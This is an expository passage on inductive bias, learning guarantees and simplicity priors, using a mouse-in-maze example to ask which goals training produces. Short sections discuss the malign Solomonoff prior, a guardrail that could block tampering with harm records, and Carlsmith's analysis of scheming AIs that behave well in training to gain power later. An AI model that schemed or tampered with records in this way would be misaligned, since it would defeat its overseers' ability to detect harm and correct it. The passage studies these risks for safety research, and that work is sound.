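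People manage to judge each other's goals anyway, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*. An example would be that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Forecasters who only want to know where the mouse will run can ignore the problem, because all the explanations lead to the same prediction. The problem matters when they ask what the mouse would do if it became better at planning, since a mouse that hates cheese would then run away from it.

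### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that Solomonoff's prior could give a lot of weight to hypotheses whose predictions are controlled by hostile agents. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is the usual write-up of this argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. These beings could work out that someone in another universe is using the prior to make important decisions. They could then make part of their own universe serve as the program's output, reproduce that person's data for years, and change the output when a decision depended on it.

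This would matter only if such a program were shorter than one that explains the data directly, and Christiano thinks it might be. The direct program has to simulate our universe and also specify which stream of data in it to print, such as the readings of one particular camera, which could take many bits. The beings can look for important data streams themselves and choose an output that is easy to specify.

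The argument depends on these lengths, which nobody has calculated. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe could not use it themselves or simulate anyone who did. They might still be able to reason about it approximately. Cole Wyeth used to object that if the prior gives serious weight to the idea that we live in a simulation, we should too, so there is no attack. He partly withdraws this objection in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks the argument does not need Solomonoff's prior.

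The argument shows that a hypothesis can be short, fit all the data so far, and still be dangerous. It does not predict how a mouse will behave, because Solomonoff's prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. A program that simulates a universe therefore gets no extra penalty for the computation, whereas a small network does a fixed amount of computation at each step.

### A bound on the probability of harm

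A cautious Bayesian can respond to such rival theories by relying on the most pessimistic one instead of averaging over them. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that does this. Before an agent acts, the guardrail finds the still-plausible theory that assigns the action the highest probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

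true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

The main step of the proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. The weight therefore stays above α, so the true theory stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's estimate. The observations don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution, so the guarantee still holds when the mazes change.

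Suppose running to the wrong place counts as harm. At a fork, a guardrail that averaged over the two hypotheses would put the risk of running to the corner at about 11%. The cautious guardrail blocks that run because it uses the cheese hypothesis, under which the run is almost certainly wrong. It also blocks a run to the cheese, because the corner hypothesis is plausible too. The mouse therefore stops at the fork, much like the learners that decline to answer when two hypotheses disagree.

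The guarantee requires the true theory to have some prior weight, and choosing α safely requires knowing roughly how much. This is easy with only two theories. But if the true theory has a weight of 2^(−103) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−33). The list of plausible theories could then be so long that almost anything would be forbidden by at least one of them.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. The agent began by giving equal probability to each of 1,024 theories about the rewards. With a small α, explosions were rare, but the guardrail rejected nearly every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about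 as well as simple averaging.

They also discuss two theories that ordinary data cannot distinguish, one about when harm occurs and one about when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the theories' relative odds stay at their prior value. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the theory about records, because the data are themselves records. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the list until then, so the guardrail could block a first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

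Calculating the posterior exactly is infeasible for any realistic set of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate it with a neural network. They list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. Li and Teng's result suggests that these errors could be worst when the true theory has a small prior weight.

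## Learning guarantees that include a prior

The finite-class bound treats every policy in the class alike and gives no useful limit when the class is infinite. Designers can fix both problems by giving each policy a weight before they see any training mazes. These weights have the same form as a Bayesian prior but serve a different purpose.

### The Occam bound

Let P(h) be the weight of policy h, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The derivation differs from the finite-class one only in how it divides up δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails:

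1. Give each policy its own share of δ, equal to δ × P(h).
2. A policy with risk above ε succeeds in all m training mazes with probability below e^(−εm). For each policy, choose the ε at which e^(−εm) equals the policy's share. This is (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.
3. The shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that succeeds in all the training mazes has a risk no greater than its own ε.

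For a policy of weight 2^(−k), this gives the *Occam bound*:

risk ≤ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) credits a bound of this kind to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s and notes that it reduces to the finite-class bound when the weights are equal.

In the earlier example, "go to the corner" has a 100-bit description and "go to the cheese" a 103-bit one. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all 10,000 training mazes, so both policies have a perfect record, and δ is 0.01. The bound on the risk is 0.0074 for the corner policy and 0.0076 for the cheese policy. A Bayesian with the same prior would give odds of 8 to 1 in favour of the corner policy. With a million mazes, the two bounds would differ by only about 0.000002, but the odds would still be 8 to 1.

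### A guarantee does not need beliefs

In the Occam bound, the weights only divide up an allowance for error, so they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. The guarantee holds however poorly the weights are chosen, provided the designers fix them before seeing the data. If the designers had given the cheese policy 100 bits and the corner policy 103, the two bounds would have changed places and the guarantee would still have been valid. But two Bayesians with these two priors would contradict each other. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, one would give the corner a probability of 89% and the other would give it 11%.

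A prior can therefore serve as weights that affect only how tight a guarantee is, or as degrees of belief that produce a forecast. The second use requires evidence that the beliefs are sensible, which the Occam bound can't provide. The bound is slightly tighter for the corner policy because the designers gave that policy more weight, and it would hold whichever policy the mouse tended to learn.

### Trading fit for simplicity

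*Structural risk minimization*, a rule that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974, works with whole classes of policies instead of single ones. The designers choose a sequence of classes, each with a finite VC dimension, and give each class a weight. The rule picks the policy with the lowest value of

training error + c × √( (VC dimension + ln(1/weight) + ln(1/δ)) / m )

Here c is a constant, and the VC dimension and weight are those of the policy's class. Suppose c is 1, δ is 0.01, there are 10,000 training mazes, and two equally weighted classes have VC dimensions of 10 and 1,000. The penalties are then about 0.04 and 0.32. A policy from the small class that fails in 10% of the training mazes therefore has a lower sum of failure rate and penalty than a policy from the large class that never fails in training. With a million mazes, the penalties fall to about 0.004 and 0.03, and the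 policy from the large class has the lower sum.

In his 2026 paper, Sterkenburg argues that this rule justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. The argument concerns people who want to use a class too rich for ordinary empirical risk minimization, and it has two premises:

1. To get certain guarantees for such a class, one must trade fit for simplicity.
2. One should aim to get those guarantees.

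One guarantee is that the training error will probably be close to the true risk, within a margin that depends on the class. The other is that the chosen hypothesis will probably be nearly as good as the best one available, within a margin that depends on the class containing the best one. In support of the first premise, Sterkenburg proves that empirical risk minimization alone cannot give a guarantee of this general kind for any class of infinite VC dimension. He concedes that the proof doesn't rule out every other method, and mentions a possible exception in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests hypotheses on held-out parts of the data.

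The main objection is that the guarantees are *model-relative*, meaning that they depend on how the designers divided the hypotheses into classes. The theory would give corresponding guarantees for any other division. The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity in induction only stand in for background facts about the subject. On that view, structural risk minimization works well if the designers happened to put good hypotheses in the early classes, so the preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world after all.

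Sterkenburg replies that the rule is a good bet even for someone who doubts the assumption. His example has 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is in the 25th class, the rule's margin is a little over half that of empirical risk minimization on the largest class. If it is only in the 100th class, the rule's margin is about 2% larger than that of empirical risk minimization. The designers can also usually tell if they have been unlucky, because the rule will pick a hypothesis with a high training error or one from a late class. They can then start again with different classes.

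This is a reasonable defence of a method, but it doesn't help predict whether training will produce a cheese-seeker or a corner-runner, because the designers could put either policy in an early class. A mouse trained in the ordinary way doesn't follow the rule anyway, and Sterkenburg makes no claim about less well-understood techniques such as stopping training early.

If a learner did follow such a rule, the weights would become part of its inductive bias. Suppose each policy forms its own class, with a penalty of

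√( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

which is the Occam penalty for policies that may make some errors. With 10,000 mazes, the penalties are 0.0608 for the corner policy and 0.0616 for the cheese policy. The learner would still choose the corner if it failed in eight training mazes and the cheese policy failed in none. The earlier Bayesian, who allowed for 1% of records being wrong, would have switched after one such maze. Trading fit for simplicity can therefore preserve a proxy goal that the data count against.

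### PAC-Bayes

*PAC-Bayes* bounds apply to a learner that spreads its choice over many hypotheses. Let P be a distribution over policies that the designers fix before seeing the data, and Q any distribution they choose afterwards. Each time the mouse enters a maze, it draws a policy from Q and follows it. In one common version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average risk under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

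The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. If Q puts all its weight on one policy h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), the same term that appears in the Occam bound. Spreading Q over several good policies reduces the divergence. For example, if 1,024 policies each have a prior weight of 2^(−110), the divergence is 110 bits when Q puts all its weight on one of them and 100 bits when Q is spread evenly over all of them.

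Q is often called the posterior, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) explains that the theorem holds for any Q, and that the choice of Q affects only how tight the bound is. Some methods train a network by minimizing the bound itself, as *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes.

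Suppose Q does come from Bayes' rule, and that the data rule out every policy with a training failure. Q is then the prior restricted to the surviving policies and rescaled, and the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1 / total prior weight of the surviving policies)

If only the corner and cheese policies fit the data, their total prior weight is 2^(−100) + 2^(−103), or about 99.8 bits as a negative base-2 logarithm. Exchanging their weights changes the forecast from 89% for the corner to 11%, but the guarantee stays the same because it depends on the total weight of the policies that fit the data, not on how that weight is divided between them.

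### Bounds for real networks

A bound is *non-vacuous* if it guarantees better performance than guessing. For large networks, researchers usually get such a bound by compressing the trained network and using the size of the compressed file as its description length. The prior is then a computable stand-in for Solomonoff's.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) cites a 2022 result for an image classifier with millions of parameters. With at least 95% probability, the classifier's error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories, is at most 16.6%.

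*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) extended such bounds to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers evaluated publicly available versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, which had already been compressed to two bits per parameter, on a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The bound on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong was 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The larger model's bound was worse because its file was much larger.

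The bounds can improve as models grow if the training text grows too. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues found this for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, 2025). In their rough example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats higher. Random guessing would give about 11 nats.

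Reinforcement learning is the most relevant case for learned goals. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. They then compressed the result by teaching a second copy of the original model to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, these changes fitted in 7,726 bits. With 456,285 training questions, a description of that length lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

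### Whether the bounds explain deep learning

Wilson argues that bounds like these resolve the puzzle raised by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' random-label experiment. VC theory penalizes a network for every function it could represent, including those that fit noise, while a prior-weighted bound penalizes it only for the function it learned. A network trained on real labels can therefore have a short description and a good guarantee. The same network trained on random labels has to store the noise, which makes its description longer and its guarantee weaker.

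He adds that the behaviour isn't special to neural networks. A 150th-order polynomial fitted with heavier penalties on higher powers will fit points on a straight line with a straight line, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson calls such a preference a *soft inductive bias*, because it favours some solutions without excluding any. He concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization, though he considers some questions open, including why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

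The opposing view is widespread, and Zhang and colleagues restated it in 2021. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) also objects that many of these bounds apply to a compressed network and may not hold for the original. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds cover new next tokens after passages in the sample, but not after new passages. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is evidence that a model's complexity is low but does not explain why.

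That last gap is the important one for forecasting goals. Wilson makes a good case that the old theory can accommodate networks that generalize well, but we can calculate the bound only after training the network and measuring its error and compressed size. Wilson also stresses that the prior in the bound need not be one the network uses, so a good bound is not evidence that training amounts to sampling from that prior.

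### When the mazes change

Only the second step of the Occam bound's derivation fails when deployment differs from training. That step assumes that a policy with high risk will probably fail in some training maze. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a policy that runs to the corner never fails in training, however often it fails in deployment, and changing its prior weight can't fix this.

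Pascal Germain and others published a PAC-Bayes bound for shifted distributions in 2013. It starts from a simple identity. In the earlier mazes with one fork, draw two policies independently from Q. Then

average error = ½ × (probability that they disagree) + (probability that both are wrong)

because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. The designers can measure disagreement in deployment without knowing the correct turns. Unlike the classical domain-adaptation bound, which uses the worst pair of hypotheses in the class, this one averages over Q.

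Suppose Q gives the corner probability 8/9 and the cheese 1/9, and the two goals require different turns at every fork in deployment. Two draws from Q disagree about 20% of the time, which adds 10 percentage points of error because only one of them is wrong each time. If the cheese is the right goal, both draws are wrong 79% of the time, for a total error of 89%. If the corner is right, both are wrong only 1% of the time, and the total is 11%. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so measuring it can't show which goal is right. Putting all the weight on the corner would eliminate the disagreement, but if the cheese is the right goal, the error would rise to 100%.

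To get a guarantee, the designers have to assume that the probability of both being wrong changes little between training and deployment. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) notes that bounds of this kind assume that the training and deployment distributions overlap.

Zhu and colleagues prove a more direct result for designers who can score the model in the new setting. If the designers fix the model before drawing the new test cases, the bound doesn't depend on the model's description length. For a mouse with a fixed policy, 1,000 scored deployment mazes would be enough to show, with 99% confidence, that its failure rate is at most about 5 percentage points above the observed rate. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialized models on the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was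 higher than the original model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject, but training on database queries lowered the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics to 4 points below the original model's accuracy.

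## Whether neural networks favour simple functions

The 8-to-1 odds in favour of the corner came from made-up description lengths. A simplicity prior can predict a real mouse's behaviour only if training works roughly as though it started from such a prior. Since 2018, researchers have tested this idea by measuring which functions neural networks compute with random weights.

### Drawing weights at random

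The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings can lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. If someone draws the weights at random from a fixed distribution, then

P(f) = total probability of the weight settings that produce the function f

This is a prior over functions, although nobody chose it. It follows from the network's design and the distribution of the weights. (Singular learning theory has a related measure, the local learning coefficient, which comes from the shape of the loss around a solution.)

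A tiny network shows how the prior can be uneven. It has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two weights, w and b. It outputs "yes" if wx + b is above zero. Both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. The output depends on the input only if w and b have opposite signs and w is larger in magnitude. Each condition has a probability of one half, so both hold in a quarter of draws. "Always yes" and "always no" therefore have a probability of 37.5% each, while "same as the input" and "opposite of the input" have 12.5% each.

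*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this prior for a network with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a table of 128 yes/no answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible tables. If all tables were equally probable, ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce any table twice.

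Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights, and some tables came up repeatedly. The r-th most common table had a probability of about 1/(89r), which is roughly 1.1% for the most common. If this pattern holds for every table, the most and least probable tables differ by about 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample could show only the most probable ones. The common tables were also simple, meaning that a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) could shorten them a lot. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the table, gave similar results. So did a larger image-recognition network tested on 1,000 photographs.

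### Why the coding theorem gives only an upper bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this pattern with a bound that two of them had derived with Kamaludin Dingle:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f.

The bound resembles the *coding theorem* of algorithmic information theory, which relies on probable outputs having short descriptions. Suppose a short program can work out the probability of every function the network might compute. An efficient code then gives shorter code words to more probable functions, so a function with probability 2^(−20) gets a code word of about 20 bits. The program and the code word together describe the function, so its complexity can't be much more than their combined length. A function that takes 100 bits to describe therefore can't have a probability far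 above 2^(−100).

But a function with a short description can still be improbable. The bound would hold even if all 2^128 tables had equal probability, because a table never needs much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't prove that any map is biased, only that any bias will take this form. They add that the functions that come up in random draws will typically be close to the bound.

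The theorem therefore can't show that a mouse is more likely to learn "go to the corner" than "go to the cheese". A shorter description gives the corner policy's probability a higher upper limit, but the actual probability could be far below that limit while the cheese policy's probability is close to its own limit.

### Training compared with random draws

Real networks are usually trained by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. A Bayesian alternative would be to draw random weights repeatedly and keep only the settings that fit all the training data. The remaining functions would have the same odds relative to one another as they had in the prior.

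Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They repeated this from a million random starting points, stopped each run when the network made no training errors, and recorded its answers on 100 other images. They estimated the Bayesian distribution with a million samples from a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical model of extremely wide networks with random weights.

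There are about 10^30 ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both training and Bayesian sampling. The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.70% of the probability for the trained networks and 99.96% for the Bayesian samples. A labelling's two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other. They also correlated strongly for other training algorithms, network designs and datasets, though less tightly in some cases. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the inductive bias in these networks is present before training.

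A factor of ten is small when the probabilities of functions that fit the training data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but it is large enough to overturn odds of 8 to 1. The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment shows that random sampling predicts which mistakes a network will make on ordinary digits, but not that it predicts what the network will do off-distribution.

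Other researchers have tested networks without gradient descent. According to *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024), Ping-yeh Chiang and others reported in 2023 that networks with randomly chosen weights generalize well if they happen to fit the training data. Chiang's group attributed this to the "loss landscape", but Teney and colleagues attribute it to the parameter-function map. They found that the result holds with a different loss function, but not with a network designed to have no simplicity bias. Later papers on the question include *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) and *Deep lifts: Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer* (2026).

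### Weakening the bias

These experiments didn't settle whether the simplicity bias is what makes networks generalize, because researchers couldn't vary the bias much. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* solves this problem by changing the *activation function*, the rule each unit applies to its total input. The usual choice, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The paper instead uses tanh, an S-shaped function, because drawing a tanh network's starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias.

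The researchers again used tables of 128 answers, training each network from 1,000 random starting points on 64 of the answers and testing it on the other 64. When the target table was simple, networks with a narrow spread of starting weights (standard deviation 1) did much better than networks with a wide spread (standard deviation 8). Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among the 2^64 tables that fit the training answers did no better than chance.

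Surprisingly, the wide-spread network still had a large simplicity bias, with its simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of wrong functions the network could learn. A prior close to 2^(−K) cancels this growth, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the prior were 2^(−0.8K) instead, the total would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of 120 bits would together be about a million times as probable as functions of 20 bits.

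The researchers also used this account to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit a random training set. The predictions closely matched the observed complexity for three targets and several training set sizes.

The direction of the networks' errors is the most useful detail for forecasting goals. The function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target when the spread was narrow, but the learned functions were typically more complex than the target when it was wide. Both networks favour simple functions, so a forecaster who knew only that might wrongly expect the network with the wide spread to err towards simplicity.

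### Which functions count as simple

Teney and colleagues studied how the bias depends on a network's components, again using random weights. They measured complexity by how quickly a network's output varies with its input, and checked this measure against compressibility. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights got larger. Layer normalization and residual connections, two standard components of modern networks, made the functions simpler. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of language models do, made them more complex. Making the networks wider had no effect on complexity.

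They also built a network with no bias towards slowly varying functions. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new inputs.

These results show that the simplicity bias depends on the network's design. A rule with a short description also may not be simple in the sense that networks favour. For example, a programmer can write the rule "answer yes if the number of ones in the input is odd" in one line, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the output varies as rapidly as possible. Standard networks struggle to learn such rules. In a related task, Teney and colleagues trained a ReLU network to classify lists of integers by the remainder of their sum. On the versions where the answer changed most often, the network fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new lists.

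The bias exists in larger models too. Teney and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 random weights 1,000 times and had it generate 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and how repetitive they were depended on the activation function. This shows that a language model's design biases it before any training, but not how much of the bias remains after training on trillions of tokens.

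### Shortcuts

A simplicity bias helps when the right rule is simple, but it can do harm when an even simpler rule also fits the training data. *Shortcut learning* means relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere, as the mouse does if it relies on the corner.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that the bias can be extreme. They called one feature simpler than another if it can separate the classes using a boundary with fewer straight pieces. In one of their datasets, each of the 50,000 training images joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks' performance fell to chance when the test images had random digits but didn't change when they had random photographs, so the networks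 had learned to use only the digit, the simpler feature.

The networks relied on the simplest feature even in a synthetic dataset where a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while each of the more complex features allowed perfect accuracy. In the Bayesian account that Mingard and colleagues tested, a function with even one training error has a posterior probability of zero, so a network could follow the simple rule only if it also memorized the exceptions. Of these experiments, this one most closely matches a mouse that keeps running to the corner even though some of its training mazes have the cheese elsewhere.

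Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built this conflict into their datasets, and they only conjecture that the problem is widespread. Morwani, Batra and colleagues write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such studies use partly artificial data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. Listing possible goals is difficult for the same reason, since "goal" has no such definition either.

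Changing a network's design can change which feature it relies on. *Neural Redshift* trained networks to estimate a number that matched both a handwritten digit and the colour of a band beside it, and multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With a small constant, which favours simple functions, the networks relied on the colour. They read the digit best with an intermediate constant and less well with larger ones.

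Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, went further by having an algorithm design the activation functions. On collages of digits and photographs with ten classes, an ordinary ReLU network made no use of the photographs. One of the new functions shifted the network towards the photographs and another shifted it towards the digits. But the shift towards the photographs was partly temporary, because networks trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the digits. Across more than 20 datasets, the ordinary ReLU bias towards simple functions was close to ideal for classifying images but too strong for many tasks involving spreadsheet data, numerical prediction or arithmetic.

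Designers could use this bias to check for shortcuts. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, and uses a deliberately limited network to detect one. For the mazes, designers could train a network too small to find cheese in arbitrary places. If it still earned nearly full reward, they would know that the mazes contained a shortcut, though not whether a larger network would use it.

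### From simple functions to simple goals

Forecasters would like to conclude that training favours simple goals. The argument would go like this:

1. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions.
2. Training largely preserves this tendency.
3. A policy that pursues a simple goal is a simple function.
4. So training tends to produce policies that pursue simple goals.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, but it comes mostly from small networks that label fixed data. None of these experiments included an agent like the mouse, whose moves affect which situations it sees next. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also suggests that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training algorithm adds. Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that training approximates Bayesian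 inference in wide networks, and studies how the approximation breaks down as networks start to learn new internal features. Large language models learn such features, so the match with random sampling may be much worse for them.

The third step is weaker still, because the experiments measured the complexity of a table of outputs. For the mouse, this table would list a move for every position in every maze. A compressed description of the table would need a destination and a method for finding paths around walls. The method is the same for both goals, and the destination may be a tiny part of the description. A policy with no destination, such as "go up, or left if a wall is in the way", could be simpler than a policy that pursues either goal, and in open mazes it would reach the top-left corner just as reliably.

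A goal that is short in English can also require a function that networks rarely compute, as with the rule about odd numbers of ones. Reaching a fixed corner may still be easier to learn than reaching the cheese, but how much easier depends on how the network receives the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found this when they changed how many times the input marked the dish.

The argument also assumes that training starts from random weights. Developers usually do a language model's final training after it has already learned from an enormous amount of text. The relevant prior is then a distribution over the functions that a little more training would produce from the weights learned so far, which depend on that text. If the mouse's network had first learned to find cheese in photographs, it might need only a small change to learn "go to the cheese".

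The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this case in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Some people argue that training will favour such systems because their goals can be simpler. Carlsmith replies that a capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward anyway to understand its situation, so the comparison should count only the complexity added by turning an existing concept into a goal. One proposal is that the goal only needs a "pointer" to the concept, and it isn't clear why a pointer to a complicated concept should be longer than a pointer to a simple one.

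Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If a model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the simplest concept instead of an average one saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith considers this a very small advantage. That is reasonable if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other uses. But if training behaves like sampling from a prior in which each bit halves the probability, a 50-bit saving makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times more likely. The size of the advantage therefore depends on why training favours simplicity and on how many bits a goal takes.

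Odds that large would have strange consequences. Carlsmith notes that if training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path training took made no difference, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that was the simplest goal available. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because the path probably matters, including the order in which a system encounters its training situations.

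## Singular learning theory and the simplicity of solutions

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of language, and estimates of how many parameters a simple goal saves depend on guesses about how networks store goals. Singular learning theory instead measures simplicity using the network's weights. Roughly, a solution is simple if it keeps working when the weights change a little.

Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory with students and collaborators since the early 2000s. The mathematician Daniel Murfet said on the podcast AXRP in 2024 that his group had spent three or four years studying what the theory implies for deep learning and, more recently, for AI alignment.

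### Many weights, one function

Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit doubles its output, and halving the weight out of it cancels the change. Any other positive factor works too, so a curve of weight settings computes the same function. If the outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing the function.

Models with this kind of redundancy are *singular*. Formally, a singular model's Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters, has no inverse at some parameter settings. This is because some small changes at those settings have no first-order effect on the predictions.

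Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, which have a single best parameter setting. As data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior narrows to a bell curve around that setting. The posterior of a singular model can instead concentrate in one region of weights and then, after enough further data, move almost entirely to another.

### The room around a solution

Take a solution w\*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks,

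V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant, and a logarithmic factor is sometimes needed as well. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A few small cases show how it works:

| Loss above the minimum | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w² | an interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | an interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

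If ε is 0.0001, the interval has length 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴, so it is ten times as long in the flatter valley.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. An unused weight adds nothing to λ, and a weight whose effect on the loss is unusually flat adds less than one half. Twice λ is therefore something like an effective number of parameters. λ depends on the training data because the loss does, so the same weights can have a different λ on different sets of mazes.

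### The free energy formula

Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w) over weight settings and sees n examples. The posterior probability of a region U is then proportional to

Z(U) = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over U

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The *free energy* of the region is F = −log Z(U), so regions with low free energy have high posterior probability. Watanabe proved that, around a solution with loss L and coefficient λ,

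F ≈ nL + λ log n

when n is large. The proof needs heavy algebraic geometry, but a rough argument explains the two terms:

1. A setting whose loss is far more than 1/n above L gets almost no weight, because the exponential is tiny there.
2. The settings that count therefore lie within about 1/n of L. By the definition of λ, their volume is about n^(−λ).
3. Each of them contributes about e^(−nL), so Z is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the formula.

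The prior affects only terms that stay constant as n grows, provided it gives some weight to the region. Those terms can still matter when n is small.

Now compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. Let ΔL be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra coefficient of the complex one. Then

F(simple) − F(complex) ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

The simple solution has the higher posterior probability while this difference is negative. The *critical sample size* n\*, where the preference switches, satisfies

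n\* / log n\* = Δλ / ΔL

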